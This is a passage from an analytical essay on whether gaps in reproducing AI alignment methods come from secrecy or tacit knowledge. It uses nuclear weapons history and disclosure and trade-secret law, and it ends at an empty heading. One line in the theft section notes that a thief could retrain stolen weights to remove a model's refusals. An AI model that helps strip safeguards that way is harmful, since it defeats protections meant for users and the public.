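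Baig and colleagues recruited their ten raters from MATS, another AI safety research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre. The raters had worked in the field and had access to experienced colleagues, but they agreed only 53 per cent of the time when they first scored proposals alone. If mentoring had given them a shared sense of what makes a good project, it didn't show in this test. This is limited evidence about judgement, because the raters may have had different mentors and specialities, and there was no comparison group without mentoring.

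A programme outside the laboratories can teach judgement but can't reveal what the laboratories withhold. Even a mentor who works at one may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Fellowships inside a laboratory can offer both contact with its researchers and access to its unpublished material. This makes their results harder to interpret, because a fellow who reproduces a method that outsiders couldn't may have learned a skill or may only have read the configuration file.

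Secondments, in which someone works temporarily for another organisation, raise the same question but also offer a way to answer it. Suppose a researcher from a government institute spends six months at a laboratory and isn't allowed to repeat its secrets afterwards. If colleagues at the institute get better at running their own experiments by working beside the returned researcher, the researcher has probably passed on a skill. If they still can't copy the laboratory's method until it releases a file, they also lacked a detail that the laboratory had withheld.

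To test whether a programme teaches judgement, its organisers could take applicants of similar ability, admit some at random and ask everyone to rate proposals before and after the programme. They would need nearly 800 independent judgements from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in agreement with experts from 53 to 60 per cent. Asking the applicants to predict the results of real experiments would be a better test, because trainees can learn to agree with their mentors without becoming more accurate.

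### Two mistakes in training

Suppose a team publishes a method for reducing sycophancy but forgets to mention that it raised the learning rate gradually over the first 200 steps. A trainee spends six weeks trying to reproduce the method. She follows the paper exactly, but every training run collapses. She concludes that she has no talent for this kind of work and applies for other jobs.

Her mistake is understandable, because the paper makes the method look easy. But missing settings were the most common gap that Liu and colleagues found in machine learning papers, so she should suspect one before doubting her ability. A mentor could check by giving her a working configuration. If her runs then succeed, she was missing a setting. If she can run the method but keeps choosing unhelpful changes to it, she may need practice.

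Programmes can make the same mistake when they select people. An applicant with a friend at a laboratory can ask about the learning rate and finish the project in a week. On paper, this applicant looks much more talented than one who spent six weeks failing. A programme could make the comparison fairer by giving every applicant working code and asking what they would try next.

A programme can also rely on reading to teach a skill that takes practice. Suppose a twelve-week course assigns 60 papers. By the end, the participants can explain every method, but they can't decide which of their own five projects to drop. Nearly all the papers described projects that worked, so the participants have never followed a project that looked promising for a month and then failed.

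In the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded, 9 per cent of the disagreements arose because one researcher did not know about earlier work, and a good reading list would have helped with those. It would have helped much less with the 23 per cent that came from different expectations, unless it included records of what had failed.

For more practice, course participants could predict the result of each experiment before running it, decide in advance what would make them stop, and then compare their choices with a mentor's. Jaffe and Sherburn saw similar habits in a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while it waited for results. It used computing 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the 95 per cent range was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Trainees could also score the TASTE proposals and read the researchers' comments, since Baig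 and colleagues share their data with AI safety researchers on request.

Delegating experiments to AI agents may leave trainees with less of this practice. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) warns of a crisis in social science graduate training as agents take over more of the research. Zhang classifies research tasks by how easily they can be written as rules and how much tacit knowledge they require, and finds that every stage of a project includes both easily codified tasks and tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. This is a framework rather than an experiment, but it identifies a difficulty for alignment programmes. Trainees can't safely delegate all the coding and keep only the judgement for themselves, because people may learn to recognise a bad result by debugging the code that produced it.

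AI agents learn largely from published work, so they have many of the same gaps in knowledge as a novice working from a reading list. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature available in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions of research but were much worse at anticipating the concrete approaches. Poorer judgement may explain some of this shortfall, but the researchers also knew about their own unfinished projects and unpublished failures, which the agents could not have found in the literature.

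## Cases where secrecy and tacit knowledge conceal each other

A mentor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and a mentor who can't explain a judgement may give a student equally unhelpful answers. Nuclear weapons research poses the same problem on a much larger scale. Governments classify most of the knowledge in their weapons laboratories, and designers there have long said that they couldn't write all of it down. Historians and sociologists have had to judge from outside how much is missing from the public record because it is secret and how much because it is tacit.

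### The uninvention argument

Many people believe that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disagreed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, drawings and computer programs.
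2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, and people lose it if they don't practise.
3. If all design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit part would disappear.
4. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat some of the inventing, even with the original documents.

They meant this in a qualified sense. A country could still succeed, and knowing that others had done it before would help.

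The version of the paper in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* defines "tacit" knowledge as knowledge that people have not put fully into words and perhaps cannot. A newspaper summary, Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, narrows this to knowledge "that cannot be written down". The difference matters because the broader definition includes omitted knowledge. A government could save omitted knowledge by paying its designers to write it down before they retired, so only strictly tacit knowledge would be sure to be lost when they died.

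Part of the evidence comes from the first bomb project. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. A plan from that autumn provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected. This shows that knowing the physics wasn't enough. But MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of what was missing could have been written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.

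They also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said they relied on judgement about what would work and which computer predictions to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

MacKenzie and Spinardi had no security clearance and asked only about unclassified matters. When a designer told them that a judgement was hard to explain, many of the possible explanations would have been illegal to give anyway. One interview partly avoids this problem. A designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and found it impossible because the subject was "too dynamic". Secrecy can't easily explain that failure, since the book's readers would have had clearance. But this was one person's attempt, and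 a team with more time might have done better.

Some of the designers also had a motive to stress tacit knowledge, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need to maintain skills through testing supported their case. However, the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend their programs.

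A voluntary three-year pause in testing, which began in 1958, showed on a small scale what a longer halt might do. Staff recalled that people increasingly trusted the computer programs during the pause, especially after some senior colleagues left. But when testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

### What later programmes took to succeed

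The chronologies that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled show that later countries took longer to develop nuclear weapons than the first did. If documents were enough, they should have needed less time.

| Country | Project began | First test | Years | Direct contact with an earlier team | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier team | No |
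| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No sign of it |

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that his colleagues had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

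Britain had sent more than 20 people to Los Alamos during the war, and they wrote a working manual from memory when they got home. Planners had hoped this would spare them most of the original work. Their first plan, in 1944, was for a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, covering both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British also changed the design as they went along, so the result wasn't a copy.

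Fuchs also worked on the British project until his arrest in 1950. Britain had his help in person, while the Soviet Union had only his documents, yet Britain took a year longer. If personal contact mattered most, Britain should have been faster. But Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority, whereas other British organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff to the British project. Money and political will could easily have mattered more than contact.

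Some of the historical evidence counts against the uninvention argument. Every overseas programme known to have tested a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded at its first attempt, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is awkward for a strong version of their view. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs also did so faster.

A more basic weakness of the chronologies is that these countries had to build an industry to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate it.

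Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American government experiment at the Livermore laboratory in California that tried to isolate the design problem. Three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons had to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, and they did. This doesn't refute the argument, because a design on paper leaves out all the practical work that occupied thousands of people elsewhere. But it does suggest that knowledge of how to build a bomb was harder to transfer than the basic idea.

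### How much of the delay was secrecy

Some of the British delay was plainly due to secrecy. Under an agreement with the Americans, the British scientists left their written records at Los Alamos, and a 1946 American law ended the collaboration. British teams then had to repeat experiments whose numerical results the Americans withheld.

Contact with experts can achieve little when they won't talk, as happened in China's nuclear weapons program. The Soviet Union sent advisers, including two nuclear weapons designers, but broke its promise to supply a prototype. Chinese colleagues remembered the designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". They left in 1960, and the Chinese recovered useful data from papers they had shredded badly. An observer who counted this as working contact would overestimate how much skill it could have passed on.

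Secrecy within a country can also cause delay. The Soviet government showed Fuchs's documents only to Khariton and a few trusted colleagues. Other scientists may have spent months reaching results that a colleague could have looked up. The few who saw the documents also had good reason to check a spy's figures before relying on them. Khariton's remark about repeating all the experiments is therefore weak evidence that the documents lacked knowledge that nobody could write down.

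Livermore comes closest to a case without secrecy. The United States founded it in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and it had no success until March 1955. Relations between the laboratories were poor, so in the experiment with four levels of help, Livermore would correspond roughly to a team that had the complete files but little working contact.

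In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis attributes Livermore's failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. This is plausible, because few of the staff had designed a weapon before. But Livermore had also deliberately chosen an approach that Los Alamos had never used. Experienced designers might have failed with it too, and the files could hardly have explained how to make it work.

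Dennis is more cautious than the word "uninvention" suggests, and calls a shortage of tacit knowledge a "show slower". It makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but seldom stops a country that has money, time and determination. The shortage can also ease as manufacturers build skills into equipment. Copying DNA in a test tube, for example, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could get the reaction to work, but a machine that anyone can buy now does it.

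This assessment fits the record well, but it doesn't separate tacit knowledge from secrets, which also slow a programme down. Dennis describes the Soviet engineers as reinventing the Americans' tacit knowledge, though some of what they reinvented may have been written down in America. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that staff at the Rocky Flats Plant, which later made thousands of weapon components, documented every process in detail, and that the laboratory still uses those records. A foreign team that spent years rediscovering such a process would have appeared to be acquiring a tacit skill.

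Livermore and the unfinished textbook make it hard to believe that secrecy explains all of the lost years. But we can't tell from the evidence how many were due to secrecy, how many to a lack of skill, and how many to a shortage of people and materials.

### Fogbank

Sometimes the people guarding a secret don't fully know it themselves. Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* quotes a former general manager at the Oak Ridge weapons plant in Tennessee: "The material is classified. Its composition is classified." The government won't say what the material does either.

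The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, then decided in the early 1990s to stop production and dismantle the plant. It later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The NNSA planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant and look for a substitute in case both failed.

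The new plant started about a year late, staff didn't use the pilot plant as intended, and work on the substitute started late. In March 2007 engineers thought they had a workable process, but the material had problems in its final tests. The NNSA spent $69 million to address the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

In 2009 Los Alamos published an explanation, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The finished material needed a particular impurity to meet the quality standard. In the 1980s this impurity came from a substance in the raw material. An extra cleaning process removed that substance from the modern raw material, so the new Fogbank did not meet the standard. The original makers had depended on the substance without realising it. Once the new team understood its role, they could control the quality better than their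 predecessors had.

Like the importance of the short lead in the TEA laser, this was unrecognised knowledge and not strictly tacit. The original workers couldn't have recorded it deliberately, but a routine record of the raw material's contents might have preserved the clue by accident.

The official accounts disagree about whether the NNSA had forgotten how to make Fogbank. The audit office concluded that it had, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. The NNSA replied, in a Q&A reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), that it had not lost the recipe and that retirements had only complicated building a new plant. Both could be partly right, since the NNSA may have kept the whole recipe as the people who wrote it understood it, but that recipe never mentioned what made it work.

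The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit showed bad management, not a lack of expertise. The construction delays support this, since their causes included an unrealistic schedule and disputes over safety rules. But the two explanations overlap, because poor management made the gap in knowledge more expensive. Practising in the pilot plant might have revealed the missing impurity much earlier.

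Secrecy made the gap harder to see. When officials refused even to name the material's purpose, outsiders would naturally assume that the officials knew how to make it. Workers at the old plant had no reason to doubt this either, because the process worked. The gap became obvious only when somebody had to start again with cleaner ingredients.

### One patent and several readings

Officials can also vary their estimate of how much know-how a document leaves out. In 1975 a British newspaper reported that several public libraries held a patent on VX, a nerve agent developed as a chemical weapon. Within ten days the copies were gone from the shelves, the government had announced a review of how it declassified documents, and the defence minister had told Parliament that the government had never patented VX. *A secret formula, a rogue patent and public knowledge about nerve gas* (Balmer, 2006)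 uses declassified papers to trace how the government's position changed.

Putting the patent in a library is a serious mistake if a competent reader needs little else to make the substance, but the patent reveals much less if making it also takes a lot of practical skill. Balmer found that people interpreting the patent differed in how much extra tacit knowledge they assumed was needed, how much they thought the patent had revealed, and what intentions and abilities they attributed to anyone who might misuse it.

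Balmer argues that secrecy allowed different readings of the same patent text in different places, and so helped the government exercise power. The public could not easily challenge an estimate of the missing know-how, because checking it would have required access to the secret work. Even honest officials could reach different estimates if they imagined different readers, since a trained chemist needs less help than a beginner.

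### Who benefits from calling knowledge tacit

Lynch proposes that sociologists study this variation directly. They would examine how people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in particular conflicts, instead of treating tacit knowledge as something a person or group possesses. He mentions labour disputes and professionals defending their autonomy. If only insiders can understand the work, outsiders have less standing to supervise it.

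The idea of tacit knowledge began partly as an argument of this kind. Dennis explains that Polanyi feared government control of science and opposed British proposals for the state to plan research. If scientists' most important knowledge is too personal for the state to possess, only people who have done research can manage it.

People have since used the difficulty of relearning nuclear weapons design for different purposes. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw in it some hope for disarmament, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. But an analyst named Ford, in a paper quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, cautions that a state might find it very hard to rebuild its weapons after a long break. Ford is responding to some advocates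 of disarmament, who think that states without weapons could still deter each other by being ready to rebuild them.

According to NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, people also cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. NukeWatch, which favours disarmament, concludes instead that the existing programmes worked once someone gave the problem enough attention.

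An argument can be true even if it benefits the person making it. Lynch's approach can show who calls a skill tacit, when they do so and what they gain, but not whether they are right. To find that out, someone has to try to write the skill down and give the result to a stranger. Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when designers who favoured a test ban accepted that tacit knowledge mattered.

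### Two claims an AI company could make

A company under pressure to disclose an alignment method could benefit from saying that nobody can write it down. *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing*, which discusses COVID-19 vaccines, points out that forcing someone to share uncodified knowledge may be much harder, legally and practically, than forcing them to share documents. A company could make this claim honestly if its managers believe engineers who say this but have never tried to write the method down.

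Several kinds of evidence would count against the claim. The company's staff in another city might have got the method working from internal documents, without help from its developers. The company might have sued a former employee for taking files, on the ground that a rival could use them to copy the method. It would then be hard to argue that the same files are useless to an auditor. If an AI agent can run the whole method from written instructions, without anyone correcting its decisions, then the method is in the instructions and the agent's general training. A model trained on the company's own past decisions would be a less clear case, since it might contain skill that its makers still can't describe.

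Conversely, a company could claim that a method is secret when it doesn't actually understand why the method works. This could also be tempting, because customers may take secrecy as a sign that the company has something valuable but would worry if they heard that a safety method works for unknown reasons.

An auditor with access to the method could ask the company to predict the effect of leaving out one step, then test the prediction. The auditor could also ask for the controlled comparisons behind each setting. A run of wrong predictions and a lack of comparisons would suggest that the company is relying on habit. The claim of secrecy could still be true, because a threshold of 0.87 may be a real secret worth protecting even if nobody knows why it works better than 0.80. Stronger evidence against the claim would be that the company couldn't repeat its own result in several attempts, or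 had no record of what it said it was protecting.

A company could end up in this position innocently. Suppose the invented team's 40,000 requests include 600 that a contractor typed carelessly, and a new engineer deletes them to improve the data. The next model does well on the usual tests but refuses many harmless requests that contain spelling mistakes. The team had kept its threshold secret for a year, believing that the threshold made the method work, and nobody had known that the careless typing mattered.

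Unlike the makers of Fogbank, the team can keep an exact copy of the old data and train on it again. But if the grader was another company's model and that company has since withdrawn it, the team may be unable to repeat the original run even with all its own files.

A company that refuses to publish a method may understand it fully, partly or hardly at all. Finding out which usually requires access to the company's records and a chance to watch its staff repeat the work.

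## What the distinction means for disclosure rules and security

Governments have begun to give outsiders some access to AI companies' records, and a few proposals would also give them access to staff. How much this helps depends on why outsiders can't reproduce a method. The case for treating the causes differently runs as follows:

1. A rule that requires written disclosure transfers only what people can write down.
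2. Some of the knowledge behind an alignment method may be impossible to write down.
3. A company could therefore obey the rule in full while outsiders remained unable to use the method.
4. Other gaps are secrets or omissions that the company could fill whenever it chose.
5. A rule that treated every gap as tacit would therefore excuse silence that the company could end.

### Objections to the argument

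Written disclosure can transfer more than the argument suggests, because a company can hand over files as well as prose. A grader trained on an expert's verdicts may reproduce judgements that the expert can't explain. Readers also bring their own skills, as did the team that rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation method from its code and data. The first premise is therefore much stronger for a rule that requires a report than for one that requires code, data and trained graders.

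The second premise lacks a proven example. In the attempts described earlier to copy alignment methods, the outsiders who fell short always lacked something that the laboratory could have written down. Research judgement is a better candidate for strictly tacit knowledge, but a team may not need much of it to copy a method that already exists. A legislature could reasonably demand documents first and deal with tacit knowledge if outsiders still fail to copy the methods.

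This makes sense even if some knowledge is tacit, because documents are usually cheaper than working contact. Suppose obtaining the documents costs $c_d$, arranging working contact costs $c_c$, and documents are enough with probability $p$. If contact always works, asking for documents first has an expected cost of $c_d + (1-p)c_c$, which is less than $c_c$ whenever

$$c_d < p\,c_c$$

If documents cost $50,000 and contact costs $1 million, starting with documents is cheaper unless the chance that they are enough is below 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores delay, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use.

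The strongest objection to the third step is that a regulator may only need to verify a method, not reproduce it. Suppose the invented team claims that its model refuses 3 per cent of harmless requests. A regulator could test this without knowing the team's confidence threshold, by sending the model 2,000 new harmless requests. If the model refused 60 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its refusal rate would be about 2.3 to 3.7 per cent, which supports the claim.

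This works less well for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, 3,000 test conversations have only about a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. Testing may also get harder as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming harder to understand why models act as they do. A regulator who can't rely on tests alone needs to know more about how the company trained the model.

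Even then, the regulator could watch the company's staff repeat the training instead of learning to do it. This could show the regulator that the method works, without the staff having to pass on any skill. Verification therefore answers much of the argument where regulators are concerned, but it doesn't help another developer who wants to use the method.

A law that never requires a company to say why something is missing can have nearly the same effect as declaring that every gap is tacit knowledge, which no legislature is likely to do. A company may have a good safety reason for keeping a threshold from the public. If it gives that reason, somebody can check it, whereas falsely claiming that nobody can write the threshold down prevents discussion of whether the secrecy is justified.

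### California's redaction rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as well as summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law took effect in January 2026, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of the new rules.

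A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A visible redaction helps distinguish secrets from skills. Suppose the invented team published a framework stating that it discards requests below a certain grader confidence, but blacked out the number and noted that attackers could exploit it. Readers would know that someone had written the number down, so the missing information could not be tacit. An investigator with the power to demand the original could read the number there.

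But the team could avoid all this by writing that it "filters uncertain requests". SB 53 doesn't require a training recipe, so a developer who leaves the number out has no redaction to justify. The rule applies to secrets within a required document, but it misses most omissions and can't reach knowledge that was never written down.

SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop covered staff from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer could reveal a secret threshold in such a report if it was relevant. But the protection depends on an employee coming forward with a concern, and it doesn't give officials a general right to question engineers about how a method works.

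The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A company that falsely claimed its main safeguard was impossible to describe might break this rule. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect managers who had good reason to believe their engineers.

SB 53 requires frameworks rather than recipes partly because companies were already publishing frameworks. The California Legislature acknowledges this in the law's findings, though it notes that not all developers reported consistently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's AI Act, concludes that modest proposals mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Rules are therefore easier to pass when they cover documents that companies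 already know how to produce.

California may soon go further. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Verifiers present during training could notice things nobody had thought to report. These are still only recommendations, although Newsom has signed separate laws that set up a framework for verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

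### The European code

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

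The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its standard documentation form asks for a general description of the main stages of training. A developer could complete this form honestly without disclosing how strongly it penalized drift in RLHF or how it worded a grader's instructions.

The Commission may also request additional information that it needs to assess compliance. In some circumstances it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. It can use these powers to obtain withheld details and many omitted ones, and an expert might also notice an unrecognised detail in the code. But these powers are a poor way to acquire a strictly tacit skill, because using them is not the same as working beside the developers.

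The Act's confidentiality rules require officials to protect trade secrets and to request only information they strictly need. This makes it easier for a company to disclose a threshold to the regulator, since its rivals won't see it. But for the same reason, European disclosure may do little for outside researchers. A university team could be no better able to reproduce a method after the company complied.

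### Evaluators inside companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go beyond requiring documents. Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives announced an outline of the bill in November 2026, promising safety frameworks, incident reports and government oversight. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes".

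*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Two competing bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. None of the three is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

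Evaluators who work on site but only test finished models may learn that a model refuses too much without learning how to correct it. To learn that, they would need to sit with the post-training team during a run, see which checkpoints the team rejected and try making some of the decisions themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) offers a closer parallel in the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens.

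Anthropic has started something similar voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators and wants the law to require them. He says they should have "employee-like access". If that includes internal discussions and training logs, evaluators could answer many questions that outsiders can't, including whether a missing detail is a secret or whether anyone in the company knows it.

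Finding suitable evaluators will be difficult. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Former employees would need less training, but might be too ready to accept their old colleagues' explanations. A government could hire newcomers, but they would take longer to recognise what they were seeing.

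The table shows what each arrangement could reach in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Documents | Questions to staff | Working contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Published, with redactions | Only when employees report a concern | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Act in force, code voluntary | Given to the AI Office on request | Formal requests to the company | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Public frameworks and incident reports | Likely, through evaluators | Possible, if evaluators join training work |
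| Anthropic's evaluators | Voluntary, under way | Likely, given employee-like access | Likely | Possible |

None of these arrangements directly covers a method's complete files, which an outsider would need before concluding that the rest was tacit. A 2025 Senate bill came closer. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that the government could have asked developers for code, training data, weights and details of training. These files would resolve most omissions, but they would also be an attractive target for thieves if officials stored them in one place.

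### What an employee may take to a new job

Trade secret law has long had to separate what a company owns from what its staff have learned. American federal law protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not it is written down. An engineer who memorises a confidential threshold can't lawfully take it to a rival, even without taking any files. But the engineer can use general skill and experience in the new job. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly protects employees' use of experience and skills acquired honestly in the normal course of their work.

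The legal line between what an employer owns and what an engineer can use elsewhere differs from the line between knowledge that people can and can't write down. Anyone can write down the advice to measure how much a score varies before believing an improvement, but an engineer can use it anywhere because it is ordinary research practice. A memorised threshold belongs to the employer even if no document contains it.

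Strictly tacit knowledge will usually count as the employee's own skill rather than the company's trade secret. In California, a company that sues under the state's trade secret law must identify the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand related evidence from the other side. This is hard to do for a skill that nobody can describe. A company might identify some of the examples on which an engineer learned to recognise bad refusals, but that wouldn't give it ownership of the engineer's ability to recognise them.

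In *xAI v. OpenAI*, a case in federal court in California, Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal secrets, or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. She ruled on the contents of the complaint, so the ruling didn't establish what the employees took or knew.

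The decision fits the principle that hiring someone from a rival isn't theft in itself. Federal law also bars courts from blocking a new job merely because of what the person knows. Researchers can therefore take tacit knowledge to a new employer, but taking files is legally risky. California goes further than most places and voids nearly all noncompete agreements, so a laboratory there can't stop a departing researcher from joining a rival for a year, as DeepMind has done in Britain.

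### The skilled reader in patent law

The disclosure test in patent law is close to the question facing an outsider with a published method. An American patent must describe an invention fully enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, which courts have interpreted to mean without "undue experimentation". *In re Wands* (1988), a federal appeals court decision, listed factors for judging this, including how much experimentation is necessary, how much guidance the patent gives and how predictable the field is.

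Some experimentation is acceptable, and a reader who has to try four learning rates would probably have no complaint. But in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected patent claims to a huge class of antibodies because the patents left scientists to find most of them by trial and error. If alignment papers had to meet this standard, a team that needed a week of tuning might accept the description as adequate, but a team that had to develop its own techniques, as ByteDance and Tsinghua did to match DeepSeek's score, would have a much better case that the description was inadequate.

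The patent test doesn't depend on why a description fails. An inventor who hides a necessary setting and one who can't explain a necessary skill both risk losing the patent. This avoids the difficult job of finding out which happened and puts the burden on the inventor, who wants the patent. But an outsider can't learn from the result what to ask for next.

American law also targets withholding directly by requiring inventors to disclose the best way they know to carry out the invention. But since 2011 courts have not been able to cancel a patent on the grounds that its inventor broke this rule, so inventors have less reason to obey it.

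If a patent involves a microorganism that a skilled reader couldn't make from the written description, the inventor can deposit a sample with a recognised institution. A company could similarly deposit a trained grader or a set of labelled refusals when its staff can't describe their judgement. Outsiders might then reproduce the method without learning the skill.

Patent offices are poorly placed to detect missing knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Secrecy in the Patent Office* points out that they evaluate documents and drawings without replicating the invention. It argues that this builds some secrecy into the system, because patents often omit knowledge that industry needs and inventors can't easily express. A regulator who reads an alignment report without running anything has the same problem.

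### Theft and recruitment

Stolen files are most valuable when they contain nearly everything a thief needs. In the invented experiment, complete files and answers from the developers raised the success rate from 15 to 65 per cent. A thief who has the files but can't question the developers might do somewhat worse, but the theft would still be well worth preventing. If complete files had raised success only to 20 per cent, a rival would gain little by stealing them and much more by hiring a developer.

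Dennis gives examples of both routes. According to news reports that he treats cautiously, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a nuclear weapon and enriched uranium in 1982. This seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, whose staff still had to learn how to build a weapon. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but Merle Tuve still brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build one in Washington. He might have managed without the graduate, but hiring someone who had done it before was safer.

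The files for an alignment method, unlike those for a weapon design, may include a working product. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the behaviour its developers trained into it without needing to understand how they did it. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. But the weights don't contain the training method, so the thief may be unable to use it to align another model.

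A rival can also use a model's answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's proposals include stricter measures against distillation, and protection for model weights and confidential algorithmic information. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it has no similar requirement for training recipes.

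Theft of files is a real concern. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The verdict didn't depend on whether anyone could have rebuilt the systems from the stolen files. To find out whether its own alignment methods could be rebuilt from files, a security team could give the files to colleagues who haven't used the methods and see how far they get.

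If the colleagues succeed, access controls and encryption protect most of what matters. If the colleagues fail, the company should worry more about losing its experienced staff. Access controls can't keep their skills in the company, but it can pay them well and train more than one person in each skill.

### Pledges to share safety methods

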